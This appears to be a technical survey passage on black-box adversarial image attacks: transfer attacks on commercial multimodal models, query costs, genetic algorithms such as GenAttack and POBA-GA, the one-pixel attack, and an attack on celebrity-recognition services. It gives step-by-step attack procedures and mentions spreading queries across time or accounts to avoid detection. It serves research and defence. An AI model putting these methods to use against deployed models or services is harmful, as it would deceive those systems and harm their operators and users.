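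Researchers have also used transfer attacks against commercial multimodal models, which take images and text and produce text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker chooses a target picture instead of a target class. The substitutes are public image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. In recent versions, the attack repeatedly crops a random part of the altered image, compares its numbers with those of the target picture, follows the gradient to change the pixels in the direction that increases the similarity, and clips the change to the budget. The attack counts as successful if another language model judges that the commercial model described the altered image as if it showed the target picture.

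In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* improves on that method by averaging the gradient over several crops.

| Model | Earlier method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
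| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |

The budget allows an MSE of up to 0.0039, four times the maximum at 8/255, and people flagged 42% of the images perturbed at that level. The results therefore show that large models still misread altered images, but not that they do so at the tiny MSEs that white-box attacks reach. The gap between Claude and the others could come from better training or from an image encoder that happens to resemble the public ones less, and transfer results alone can't distinguish these explanations.

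### Query limits and detection

A commercial service can make querying slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues gave Clarifai's price for one model as at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. These figures give an idea of how long the attacks above would take and how much they would cost, although the figures come from different services and date from 2018 and 2019.

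| Attack on one image | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree, small budget | 1,000 | 33 seconds | free |
| NES with all confidences | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $22 |
| HopSkipJump, larger budget | 20,000 | 11 minutes | $42 |
| Boundary Attack, run to the end | 1,200,000 | 11 hours | $2,900 |
| NES with labels only | 2,700,000 | 25 hours | $6,500 |

Such limits would have discouraged most attackers in 2017. They matter much less against an attack that needs 1,000 queries, unless the attacker wants to alter many images.

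Detection may be a more serious obstacle. All these searches submit long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Chen and colleagues point out that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud and block them. They also suggest limiting queries near the decision boundary, or answering "unknown" when confidence is low, since every decision-based attack has to work close to the boundary. An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over time or over several accounts.

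Neither measure changes the classifier's decision boundary. An attacker can make an adversarial image on another model and submit it in a single query, with no earlier queries to raise suspicion, and an attacker who later obtains the weights can use gradients instead. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues argue that developers who test a defence should assume at least that the attacker knows the network's design and training method and can query it.

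## How a genetic algorithm finds an adversarial image

A genetic algorithm keeps several altered images from each step to the next, whereas NES and Square Attack keep only one. It scores the images, mixes the pixel values of the better ones and adds small random changes. It never computes or estimates a gradient, so it needs only the classifier's scores.

| Term | Meaning for images |
|---|---|
| Population | the altered copies of the original that the program currently keeps |
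| Fitness | a number computed from the classifier's scores for one copy, higher being better |
| Selection | a random draw of parents that favours fitter copies |
| Crossover | building a new copy from some pixel values of one parent and the rest from another |
| Mutation | small random changes to some pixel values of the new copy |
| Elitism | carrying the fittest copy into the next round unchanged |

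One round of selection, crossover and mutation is a generation. Each new copy takes one query, because the program has to submit it to learn its fitness. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general loop in which old and new candidates compete for places in the next generation. GenAttack instead keeps only the best old candidate, so the best fitness can't fall from one generation to the next, provided the classifier always gives the same image the same scores.

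### GenAttack step by step

GenAttack is a targeted attack that uses the confidences of all the classes. The attacker supplies the original image x, a target class t, an L-infinity limit ε and a population size N. Alzantot and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Make N copies of x and add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Submit the copies and compute the fitness of each from its confidences p:

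$$F = \log p_t - \log \sum_{c \neq t} p_c$$

3. Find the fittest copy. If the classifier labels it t, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep that copy for the next generation.
5. Turn the fitness values into selection probabilities, using a temperature τ:

$$P_j = \frac{e^{F_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{F_k/\tau}}$$

6. For each of the other N − 1 places, draw two parents with these probabilities. The draw can pick the same copy twice.
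7. Build a child one pixel value at a time, taking each value from the first parent with probability q and from the second parent otherwise.
8. Mutate the child. Each pixel value has a probability ρ of receiving a random change between −αε and αε.
9. Clip the child so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, then go back to step 2.

The confidences add up to 1, so the fitness is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the target's confidence. It is zero when p is 50% and negative below that. Ranking the candidates by p alone would give the same order. Alzantot and colleagues wanted the fitness to also reward a fall in the other classes' confidences, but those total 1 − p, so their total falls whenever p rises.

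The logarithm widens the fitness gaps between candidates. Doubling the target's confidence from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the fitness by 0.69, as much as going from 33% to 50%. Selection can therefore favor a promising candidate while the target's confidence is still low. Huawei (2019) published its own version of the attack with a fitness of p − (1 − p) and a default temperature of 0.3. There, a candidate at 0.2% is less than 1% more likely to become a parent than one at 0.1%. With the logarithm and the same temperature, it is ten times as likely.

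### One generation on a four-pixel image

Take a greyscale image with pixel values 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, a limit of 0.1 and a classifier with two classes. Suppose that the fitness of a perturbation δ is

$$F = -1 + 10\,(\delta_1 - \delta_2 + \delta_3 - \delta_4)$$

The attacker doesn't know this invented formula and sees only the confidences. The unaltered image gives the target class 27%. With a population of four and a temperature of 1, the first generation might look like this:

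| Candidate | Perturbation | Target's confidence | Fitness | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08, +0.02, −0.04, −0.06 | 45% | −0.2 | 45% |
| B | −0.05, −0.07, +0.06, +0.03 | 38% | −0.5 | 33% |
| C | +0.01, +0.09, +0.02, +0.04 | 12% | −2.0 | 7% |
| D | −0.03, +0.01, −0.08, −0.09 | 21% | −1.3 | 15% |

No candidate has reached 50%, so the attack continues. A keeps its place because it is the fittest. Suppose the parents drawn for the other three places are A and B, A and D, and B twice. Each pixel value has a one in four chance of mutating by up to 0.05.

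| Parents | After crossover | Mutation | After clipping | Target's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.08, −0.07, −0.04, −0.06 | first pixel +0.04 | +0.10, −0.07, −0.04, −0.06 | 71% |
| A and D | −0.03, +0.02, −0.04, −0.09 | third pixel −0.02 | −0.03, +0.02, −0.06, −0.09 | 23% |
| B and B | −0.05, −0.07, +0.06, +0.03 | fourth pixel −0.04 | −0.05, −0.07, +0.06, −0.01 | 48% |

The first child took its second pixel from B, which had a helpful change there, and the rest from A. Mutation then moved its first pixel to +0.12, and clipping brought that pixel back to the limit. The second child was worse than A, and mutation made it worse still. The third was a copy of B that improved only through mutation. When the program submitted the children, it found one above 50% and stopped after seven queries, four for the first generation and three for the second.

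Before mutation, A and B can produce 16 different children, with confidences from 8% to 85%. Five of the 16 would fool the classifier, although neither parent does. The children's average fitness still lies between the fitnesses of the parents, because fitness here is a linear function of the pixels. Crossover helps because the children vary and selection keeps the best.

### The printed crossover rule

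The paper on GenAttack gives the probability of taking a pixel value from the first parent as

$$q = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

For A and B, A's share is −0.2/−0.7, or 29%. The child would take most of its pixels from B, the worse parent, because when both numbers are negative, the formula gives the larger share to the lower one.

The attack stops once the target class is the top class, which it must be if its confidence exceeds 50%. Every pair of parents therefore has fitness values of zero or less, and the printed rule takes more pixels from the worse parent whenever the two differ. The effect is small early in the search. If the parents have target-class confidences of 0.1% and 0.2%, the better one still supplies 47% of the pixels. The effect is severe near the end, when a parent at 49% supplies only about 5% of the pixels if the other is at 30%.

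The code that Alzantot and colleagues released uses the selection probabilities instead:

$$q = \frac{P_1}{P_1 + P_2}$$

These are always positive, so the better parent supplies more of the child. In the example, parent A would supply 57% of the pixels. The paper's text also describes the choice as following the selection probabilities, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. Huawei's version uses the same rule as the released code. Anyone who programs the attack from the printed formula gets a different algorithm.

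In the released code, the temperature controls how much two parents are mixed. At the default of 0.1, parent A would supply 95% of the pixels and parent B 5%, so the child would be nearly a copy of A. Parents whose fitness differs by only 0.01 still contribute almost equally.

The code differs from the paper in other ways too. Its starting noise changes only a share of the pixel values, set by the mutation rate. It also stops when any candidate reaches the target class, even if that candidate isn't the fittest. This can happen when the classifier gives the fittest candidate 40% for the target class but 45% for another, and gives a second candidate 35% for the target and no more than 30% for any other class. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the paper uses a population of six and a mutation probability of 5%. The code's example commands use a population of four, and a mutation probability of 30% for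 MNIST.

### Changes for ImageNet

The method as described so far needed a median of 97,493 queries per image on Inception-v3. Two changes together reduced this to 11,081.

The first change is to evolve a noise image of 96 by 96 pixels and enlarge it to 299 by 299 before adding it to the photograph, so the search adjusts 27,648 numbers instead of 268,203. The enlargement is bilinear, so the change to each pixel is a weighted average of up to four neighbouring noise values. An average can't exceed the largest of its inputs, so noise within the limit stays within it. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) cites an earlier observation that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. The best changes to them are therefore often similar, so little is lost by using the smaller noise image.

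The second change is to shrink the mutations when progress stalls. The program counts a stall when the best fitness hasn't improved for 100 generations. After k stalls, the mutation probability and range are

$$\rho = \max(0.1,\; 0.5 \times 0.9^k), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.15,\; 0.4 \times 0.9^k)$$

With a limit of 0.05, the largest possible mutation starts at 5 grey levels and falls to just under 2 after ten stalls. The share of noise values that mutate falls from half to a tenth after 16 stalls. Large mutations make fast progress at first, but later they are more likely to spoil a good candidate than to improve it. In tests by Alzantot and colleagues, the shrinking rate needed fewer queries than any fixed rate they tried. Their main ImageNet results combine both changes, so they don't show how much each contributed.

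A larger population contains more variety and needs fewer generations, but each generation takes more queries. A population of 51 submits ten times as many new images per generation as a population of six, so it saves queries only if it succeeds in less than a tenth of the generations. Alzantot and colleagues compared several sizes on 20 images and chose six as a reasonable balance between generations and queries. Twenty images are too few to show that six is better than, for example, four or ten.

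### Queries compared with ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO on the same kinds of network as in the ZOO experiments. They gave each image a random target class and set GenAttack's L-infinity limit to the average L-infinity distance of ZOO's successful images. They allowed GenAttack up to 100,000 queries per image, or a million on ImageNet.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception-v3) |
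|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| L-infinity limit | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GenAttack, success rate | 100% | 96.5% | 100% |
| GenAttack, median queries | 996 | 804 | 11,081 |
| ZOO, success rate | 98% | 93.3% | 18% |
| ZOO, median queries | 2,118,222 | 2,064,798 | 2,611,456 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO appears to need more than 2,000 times as many queries as GenAttack. Most of that gap probably comes from how queries were counted, since GenAttack stops at its first success, while ZOO keeps running to shrink the perturbation. ZOO's median query counts on the two datasets are also almost equal, as expected if most runs continued for a fixed number of steps.

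Tu and colleagues counted ZOO's queries up to the first success. The mean was between 13,325 and 35,738 on MNIST and between 10,015 and 25,538 on CIFAR-10, depending on the starting weight of the penalty. These means are 12 to 36 times GenAttack's medians, but the ratio is approximate because it compares means with medians and because Tu and colleagues ran ZOO on reduced noise images. The gap is still large on ImageNet, where ZOO took a mean of 2.2 million queries to reach its first success, about 200 times GenAttack's median.

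### Tests against defences

Alzantot and colleagues also attacked four defences. Ensemble adversarial training adds images made against other networks to the training data. The other three alter each image before the network classifies it. Bit-depth reduction removed three bits from each pixel value, leaving 32 levels instead of 256. JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 75, discarded fine detail. Total variance minimisation dropped half the pixels at random and reconstructed a smoother image from the rest.

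| Dataset and defence | L-infinity limit | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| CIFAR-10, total variance minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
| ImageNet, none | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet, ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |
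| ImageNet, bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| ImageNet, JPEG | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |

A limit of 0.15 allows an MSE of up to 0.0225, nine times the maximum at a limit of 0.05. The results at 0.15 are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and the JPEG rates can't be compared with the undefended ones.

On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on only 8% of images with bit-depth reduction and on none with JPEG compression. ZOO compares two copies of an image that differ by 0.0002 in one pixel value, and rounding to 32 levels usually makes them identical. GenAttack's mutations change many values at once by up to 0.02, so some cross to another level and change the scores. GenAttack's advantage here comes from its larger steps, which an attack without a population could also use.

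Ensemble adversarial training is meant to stop adversarial images transferred from other networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the network's weights, still succeeded on every test image, so close adversarial examples existed. Without the weights, GenAttack found them for 95% of the images, using about twice its usual number of queries, while ZOO found them for 6%.

Total variance minimisation is random, so the same image gets different scores each time. Alzantot and colleagues therefore averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 queries and counted a success only if the classifier gave the target label three times in a row. The defence also cut the network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 80% to 40%, because the network hadn't been trained on reconstructed images. The attack's 70% success rate against this weakened classifier doesn't show how well it would work against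 one trained on such images.

### A size limit without a small MSE

GenAttack's fitness function contains no term for the size of the perturbation, so only the limit on how much each pixel value can change keeps the perturbation small. A candidate that changes every pixel value by the full limit ranks above one that barely changes the image if it raises the classifier's confidence in the target class slightly more.

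In the four-pixel example, the successful child has an MSE of 0.0050. The exact formula for a linear classifier gives a minimal perturbation of 0.025 per pixel, or an MSE of 0.000625, so the attack stopped at eight times the minimum MSE.

The starting noise is already large. Uniform noise within a limit of ε has an MSE of ε²/3, which is 0.03 for the MNIST limit of 0.3. Clipping roughly halves this, because most MNIST pixels are black or white and can change in only one direction. By comparison, ZOO's average L2 distance in its own MNIST experiments corresponds to an MSE of about 0.005.

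GenAttack's reported "per-pixel L2" on Inception-v3 was 0.00023. If that figure is an MSE, it is about 23 times the Boundary Attack's median of 0.0000099 for a chosen class on VGG-19. More likely, the MSE is about 0.0016, which is about 160 times that median. Either ratio is rough, because the networks, image sizes and target classes differ, and GenAttack's figure is probably a mean rather than a median. GenAttack also stops at its first success, while the Boundary Attack keeps reducing the distance to the original image.

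Some programs don't enforce the limit. Huawei's version clips the starting noise to the limit, but afterwards checks only that pixel values stay within their valid range. Mutations can add up over many generations and push the perturbation past the limit, so measuring the finished image is more reliable than trusting the setting.

### Whether the population and crossover earn their cost

NES is the fairest comparison for the unmodified genetic algorithm, because neither uses a reduced noise image and both attacked Inception-v3 within a limit of 0.05.

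| Attack on Inception-v3, chosen class | Noise image | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm without the ImageNet changes | full size | 97,493 |
| NES, as measured by Alzantot and colleagues | full size | 14,737 |
| NES, as measured by its developers | full size | 11,550 |
| GenAttack | 96 × 96 | 11,081 |

With a full-size noise image, the genetic algorithm needed about seven to eight times as many queries as NES. GenAttack needed as few queries as NES only when it used a smaller noise image and shrinking mutations. Alzantot and colleagues report that it then needed 25% fewer queries than NES, but the saving falls to 4% if one uses the median from NES's developers, who attacked other images. An attacker could also give NES a smaller noise image, which Tu and colleagues suggest would reduce its queries.

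Meunier and colleagues tested searches that have no crossover. The simplest, the (1+1) evolution strategy, makes a random change to a single image, keeps the result if it is better, and adjusts the size of its changes according to how often they succeed. Another, CMA-ES, draws several candidates per round from a bell curve, then shifts and reshapes the curve towards the best ones. Both divide the image into square tiles and apply the same noise to every pixel in a tile.

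Using such methods, Meunier and colleagues made Inception-v3 assign a chosen class to every image, with an average of 6,662 queries. That is 40% below GenAttack's median, although the images and settings differed. When any wrong class counted as success, they succeeded on 99.2% of images with an average of 630 queries. They expected the single-image search to suit this easier task and a simplified CMA-ES to suit targeted attacks, which need more precision. In a targeted attack, a population may therefore justify the queries it uses by helping the search learn which changes work, without mixing parents.

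Square Attack is simpler still and keeps only its current best image. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where any wrong class will do, it needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as a leading earlier attack (not GenAttack). *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks on defended classifiers, warns that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks. Square Attack's success is therefore strong evidence that untargeted attacks don't need a population, but weaker evidence that targeted attacks like GenAttack's don't need one.

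*BreakingBED* (2021) describes GenAttack as faster than LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels at a time and builds greedily on the best result. This doesn't show that crossover helps, because the two attacks differ in more than whether they use a population.

Later genetic attacks differ in how they do crossover. *A Black-box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm* (2019) chooses each pixel value independently from either parent, on the grounds that this produces more new combinations. *POBA-GA* (2019) also mixes pixel by pixel, but with a random mask that favours neither parent. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) swaps one continuous stretch of the image, because this worked better than swapping everything after a single cut. Swapping a continuous stretch keeps neighbouring pixels together,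 which may preserve useful patterns that pixel-by-pixel mixing breaks up.

Agarwal and Pope (2024), in *GenGradAttack*, describe a hybrid that adds an estimated gradient step to each child. They report a median of 556 queries on MNIST, compared with 996 for GenAttack. Their count is doubtful because, by their own formula, estimating one full gradient for an MNIST digit takes 1,568 queries, nearly three times their median for a whole attack. They also report an L2 distance of 32.64 for one ImageNet picture, although a limit of 0.05 per pixel value allows at most 25.9 on Inception-v3. They give GenAttack's success rate on MNIST as 100% in the abstract but 94.25% in the results.

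Alzantot and colleagues varied GenAttack's population size and mutation rate, but report no run without crossover. A simple experiment could compare three versions of GenAttack on the same images, with the same noise size and mutations: the published version, one with crossover switched off, and one with a single parent. Until someone runs this experiment, the best-supported explanation for GenAttack's low query count is the smaller noise image and the mutation schedule.

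An attacker using a genetic algorithm can submit a whole generation at once, so GenAttack's median of 11,081 queries takes about 2,200 rounds of five. NES can also submit its 50 noisy copies together, and its median attack took only 231 rounds. If a service limits requests per minute, both methods lose much of the benefit of submitting queries together.

Dong and colleagues say evolutionary search can also handle choices that have no gradient, such as the words of a prompt, and can keep several different solutions or balance several goals. An attacker who wants one image within a fixed limit needs none of these abilities. Some recent work has therefore moved away from pixels. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) criticises pixel-based genetic attacks for lacking any guide to what an image means, and instead searches among the inputs of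 a generative model, a network that produces pictures from short lists of numbers. The population then has a much smaller space to explore, a few hundred numbers instead of 268,203 pixel values, but the resulting picture is not necessarily close to any particular original.

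## Evolutionary attacks that also shrink the perturbation

If a search rewards only misclassification, as GenAttack does, its candidates tend to drift to the edge of the perturbation budget. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper saw this in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, where most of the images their attack evolved were on the edge of the L-infinity budget.

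### Subtracting the size from the fitness

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for size:

$$F = p_t - \alpha\,\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}_{\max}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the classifier's confidence in the target class, $\text{MSE}_{\max}$ is the largest MSE in the population, and α is the penalty weight. Suppose all three candidates in a population fool the classifier.

| Candidate | Target's confidence | MSE | F at α = 0 | F at α = 0.5 | F at α = 2 |
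|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.0040 | **0.95** | 0.45 | −1.05 |
| B | 80% | 0.0010 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.30 |
| C | 55% | 0.0002 | 0.55 | 0.53 | **0.45** |

A has the highest fitness of the three for any weight below 0.2, B between 0.2 and 1.25, and C above 1.25. But if the weight is too large, the search returns to the original image, which doesn't fool the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives the original image a target confidence of 1%. That image has a fitness of 0.01 whatever the weight, because its MSE is zero, so it beats C at any weight above 10.8.

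#### POBA-GA

*POBA-GA* avoids this problem by applying the penalty only to candidates that already fool the classifier. Its attack is untargeted, and the fitness is

$$F = \begin{cases} p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{true}} - \alpha\,Z(\delta)/Z_{\max} & \text{if the label is wrong} \\ p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{true}} & \text{if the label is still right} \end{cases}$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest confidence among the wrong classes and $Z_{\max}$ is the largest size in the population when the attack first succeeds. Ignoring size until then saves queries, because the search can take whatever change flips the label soonest.

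The developers measure size with a formula of their own, which they consider closer to human vision than L2. With the settings they use during the attack, it is

$$Z(\delta) = \sum_i \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{3-15|\delta_i|}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{3}}\right)$$

A change of 0.1 adds 0.14 to Z, a change of 0.4 adds 0.91, and a change of 1 adds only 0.95. On a greyscale image, changing one pixel by 0.4 gives the same MSE as changing sixteen pixels by 0.1, but Z is 0.91 for the single change and 2.2 for the sixteen. Minimising Z therefore favours a few strong changes over many weak ones and doesn't always minimise the MSE. Even so, in a test on VGG-19 with 5,000 queries per image, the attack's final perturbations were about 25% smaller with a Z penalty than with an L2 penalty. The test used one network and one value of α, and that value may penalise size more strongly under one measure than the other.

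The mutation step also helps to shrink the perturbation. It multiplies a few existing changes by random factors between 0 and 2, so it can reduce a change to almost nothing. It can't introduce a change where there was none, so the starting noise and crossover determine which pixels change.

Two of the printed rules don't work if implemented literally. The first sets a candidate's chance of becoming a parent to its fitness divided by the total fitness. Until a candidate flips the label, every fitness is negative, so of two candidates at −0.1 and −0.9, the worse one has a 90% chance. The search can still improve, because only the best of the parents and children survive. The second problem is the weight α, which the developers set to 3. A candidate that has just flipped the label with the population's largest perturbation then has a fitness of at most −2, so it ranks below every candidate that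 hasn't flipped the label, since their fitness never falls below −1. Ranking all successful candidates above all unsuccessful ones would fix this.

Like *GenAttack*, *POBA-GA* gives sizes as "per-pixel L2" without a formula, but in *POBA-GA* the unit is probably the MSE. Its figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack on three ImageNet networks, 0.57, 0.22 and 0.076 millionths, exactly match the median MSEs that Brendel and colleagues reported. If so, its results are as follows, with MSEs in millionths.

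| Network | Success rate | Queries to first success | Total queries | MSE | MSE of the Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 94 | 423 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 78 | 381 | 68 | 6.4 |
| VGG-19 | 96% | 536 | 3,786 | 15 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 492 | 3,614 | 14 | 0.21 |
| Inception-v3 | 95% | 471 | 3,573 | 17 | 0.42 |

On VGG-19, the attack used 86% of its queries after the label had flipped. It reached an RMS distortion of about one grey level, but its MSE was still 43 times that of the Boundary Attack, which had 125,000 queries. Much of the gap comes from stopping early, since the developers report an MSE of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ on ImageNet with a weight of 10 and 54,000 queries.

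POBA-GA's perturbations appear much smaller than ZOO's in the same comparison, but the two figures may be in different units. The comparison lists 0.00058 for ZOO on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.00054 that Tu and colleagues reported, which was most likely the L2 distance divided by the number of pixels. If the 0.00058 was calculated the same way, POBA-GA's advantage over ZOO in MSE falls from a factor of 8.5 to 1.7.

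The attack can also work without access to the classifier's confidences. Like the label-only version of NES, it estimates them from noisy copies, with 100 copies of each candidate. This reduced the success rate from 98% to 73% and raised the number of queries to first success from 536 to 6,276.

#### A penalty with little to select

Lapid and colleagues responded to the images at the edge of the budget by adding the L2 distance to their fitness, which their program minimises:

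$$F = f_y(x') - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x') + \lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

λ is set to 1, but the penalty probably has little effect because the search rarely produces a smaller perturbation. The search uses the stripes and squares of Square Attack. A mutation adds or subtracts 2ε inside a square and clips the result to the limit, so a value at +ε either stays there or moves to −ε. If the stripes cover the whole image, all candidates have nearly the same L2 distance, except where pixel values reach black or white before the ε limit. The program also stops at the first success, so it doesn't try to shrink the perturbation afterward.

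At a limit of 24/255, which allows an MSE of up to 0.0089, the median attack on each of three ImageNet networks took a single query, because the stripes alone changed the label before any evolution. The limit of 6/255 is therefore a better test of the search.

| ImageNet network, limit of 6/255 | Lapid and colleagues: success | Median queries | Square Attack: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
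| Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99% | 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99% | 248 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |

Lapid and colleagues used a population of 70, while Square Attack keeps one image. The similar results add to the evidence that an untargeted attack gains little from a population. The MSE is probably close to the maximum of 0.00055 in both attacks.

### Keeping the objectives apart

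An attacker can avoid choosing a weight by treating the confidence and the MSE as separate objectives. Candidate a dominates candidate b if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one:

$$p_a \ge p_b, \quad \text{MSE}_a \le \text{MSE}_b, \quad \text{with at least one strict inequality}$$

This is called Pareto dominance. In the example, none of A, B and C dominates another. A fourth candidate with a confidence of 70% and an MSE of 0.0015 would be worse than B on both measures.

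A typical search puts all the candidates that no other candidate dominates in the top rank. It then gives the next rank to the undominated candidates among the rest, and so on. The search fills the next generation from the top rank down. If only part of a rank fits, it keeps the candidates that differ most from their neighbours, so the population stays spread out. At the end, the attacker can choose the image that fools the classifier with the smallest MSE.

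The approach can also keep candidates that would not rank first at any weight. If B's confidence were 60% instead of 80%, A would beat it at every weight below 0.47 and C would beat it at every weight above 0.25, so B would never rank first. But B would still have a higher confidence than C and a smaller MSE than A, and its children might be better than A's or C's.

No candidate can dominate the unaltered image, because its MSE is zero. The population can fill up with nearly unaltered images that don't fool the classifier, and evaluating each one uses a query. A simple remedy is to rank every candidate that fools the classifier above every one that doesn't.

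Lapid and colleagues describe a 2020 attack by Prochazka and Neruda that minimises the class score and the distance from the original as two objectives. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, by Nesmachnow and Toutouh, cites a multi-objective genetic attack by Wu and colleagues that succeeded on more than 60% of CIFAR-10 images. A success rate is a poor summary of such a search because it doesn't show how large the perturbations are. Dong and colleagues name hypervolume as a common alternative. For confidence and MSE, hypervolume is the area of all combinations, up to a chosen worst case, that at least one candidate dominates.

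### Limiting the number of changed pixels

If at most k of an image's N pixels may change, the MSE can't exceed k/N. Su, Vargas and Sakurai took this to its extreme in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017). For an untargeted attack, the search solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; p_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \text{ changing at most one pixel}$$

A one-pixel attack can use any new colour, so the MSE can reach 0.00098 on a 32 by 32 image but only 0.00002 on a 224 by 224 image.

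The attack uses differential evolution, a method that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the search starts with 400 candidates, each a list of five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. Differential evolution then works as follows:

1. For each candidate, choose three others, a, b and c, at random.
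2. Build a child a + r(b − c), where r is a fixed factor.
3. Submit the image with the child's pixel. If the confidence in the true class is lower than with the parent's pixel, the child replaces the parent.
4. Repeat, and use the best survivor.

The candidates are scattered at first, so the differences between them and the steps are large. As the candidates gather around a few promising pixels, the steps become smaller without any schedule. The search does not use crossover.

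A 32 by 32 image allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes, but if the score rises or falls steadily with each colour channel, only 8,192 of them need testing. The best colour at any pixel then has every channel at 0 or 1, which leaves eight colours to try at each of the 1,024 pixels. Lapid and colleagues note that the one-pixel attack sometimes needed thousands of queries, so an evolutionary search may not use many fewer queries than trying all 8,192.

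*A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates of 64% to 72% for three networks on a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, and 16% for AlexNet on ImageNet. The rates are 23% to 35% on the original CIFAR-10, where it describes the attack scenarios as more limited. The 2018 survey reports success on 71% of images, with an average confidence of 97% in the wrong label. Its figures probably come from an earlier version of the experiments. Success rates can also depend on which images are counted. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) uses the same search settings but ignores images that the network had already misclassified.

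A one-pixel change can have an MSE of up to 0.00098, about 175 times the lowest median that Brendel and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, yet the attack fails on most of the original CIFAR-10 images. An attacker limited to one pixel can't make many small changes whose effects add up. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* also points out that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may withstand this one, and vice versa.

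Dong and colleagues list two later methods, SparseEvo (2022) and one from a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues. SparseEvo needs only the classifier's final label. Each candidate is a list of yes-or-no entries that mark which pixels to change, and the search looks for the fewest changed pixels that keep the label wrong. Zhao and colleagues use differential evolution to find one-pixel changes in many different places, revealing which regions of an image are vulnerable.

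### Flipping the label first, then reducing the MSE

A search can also handle the two goals in sequence. It first maximises the margin of a wrong class and ignores size. Once it has a wrong label, it switches to

$$F = \begin{cases} -\text{MSE} & \text{if the label is wrong} \\ -\infty & \text{if the label is right} \end{cases}$$

In the example with three candidates, C wins as soon as the program switches, because all three fool the classifier and C has the smallest MSE. The program doesn't need a weight, but the classifier ends up less confident in the wrong label. The final image is close to the decision boundary, so a small disturbance such as JPEG compression may restore the right label.

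Even a simple second stage can remove much of the excess perturbation. In the earlier four-pixel example, the successful child had changes of +0.10, −0.07, −0.04 and −0.06, for an MSE of 0.0050. Shrinking them by the same factor until the label is about to flip back reduces the MSE to 0.0014, and a binary search finds that factor in about ten queries. The third change worked against the attack, so restoring that pixel before scaling reduces the MSE further, to 0.00087, compared with the minimum of 0.000625.

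#### Amazon's and Naver's celebrity recognition

Kim and Woo (2018), in *When George Clooney Is Not George Clooney*, tested a genetic attack on two commercial services that name the celebrity in a photograph. Their attack is also called GenAttack but is separate from that of Alzantot and colleagues. It minimises

$$f = P_{\text{true}} - P_{\text{wrong}} + \gamma\,L_1$$

where $L_1$ is the mean absolute change and γ is between 0.01 and 0.1. The services returned only their top answer, so the program set the other probability to zero.

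While the service still labels the image correctly, mutation adds a little random noise. Once the label changes, mutation instead picks 2% of the pixels in the noise, reduces their changes by 30%, and keeps the result if the fitness improves. The program can repeat this up to five more times. Crossover divides the noise at a random point and swaps one quarter of it between two parents.

Amazon's service initially recognised 112 of 119 celebrities, and the attack made it give another name for 97 of them (86.6%). Naver's service initially recognised fewer than 50, and the attack fooled it on all of them. Kim and Woo counted "unrecognised" as a failed attack, a stricter rule than in the Boundary Attack's test on Clarifai. They also repeated the attack on ten images that had fooled only one service, using a fitness function that summed the results from both, and seven of the ten then fooled the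 other service as well.

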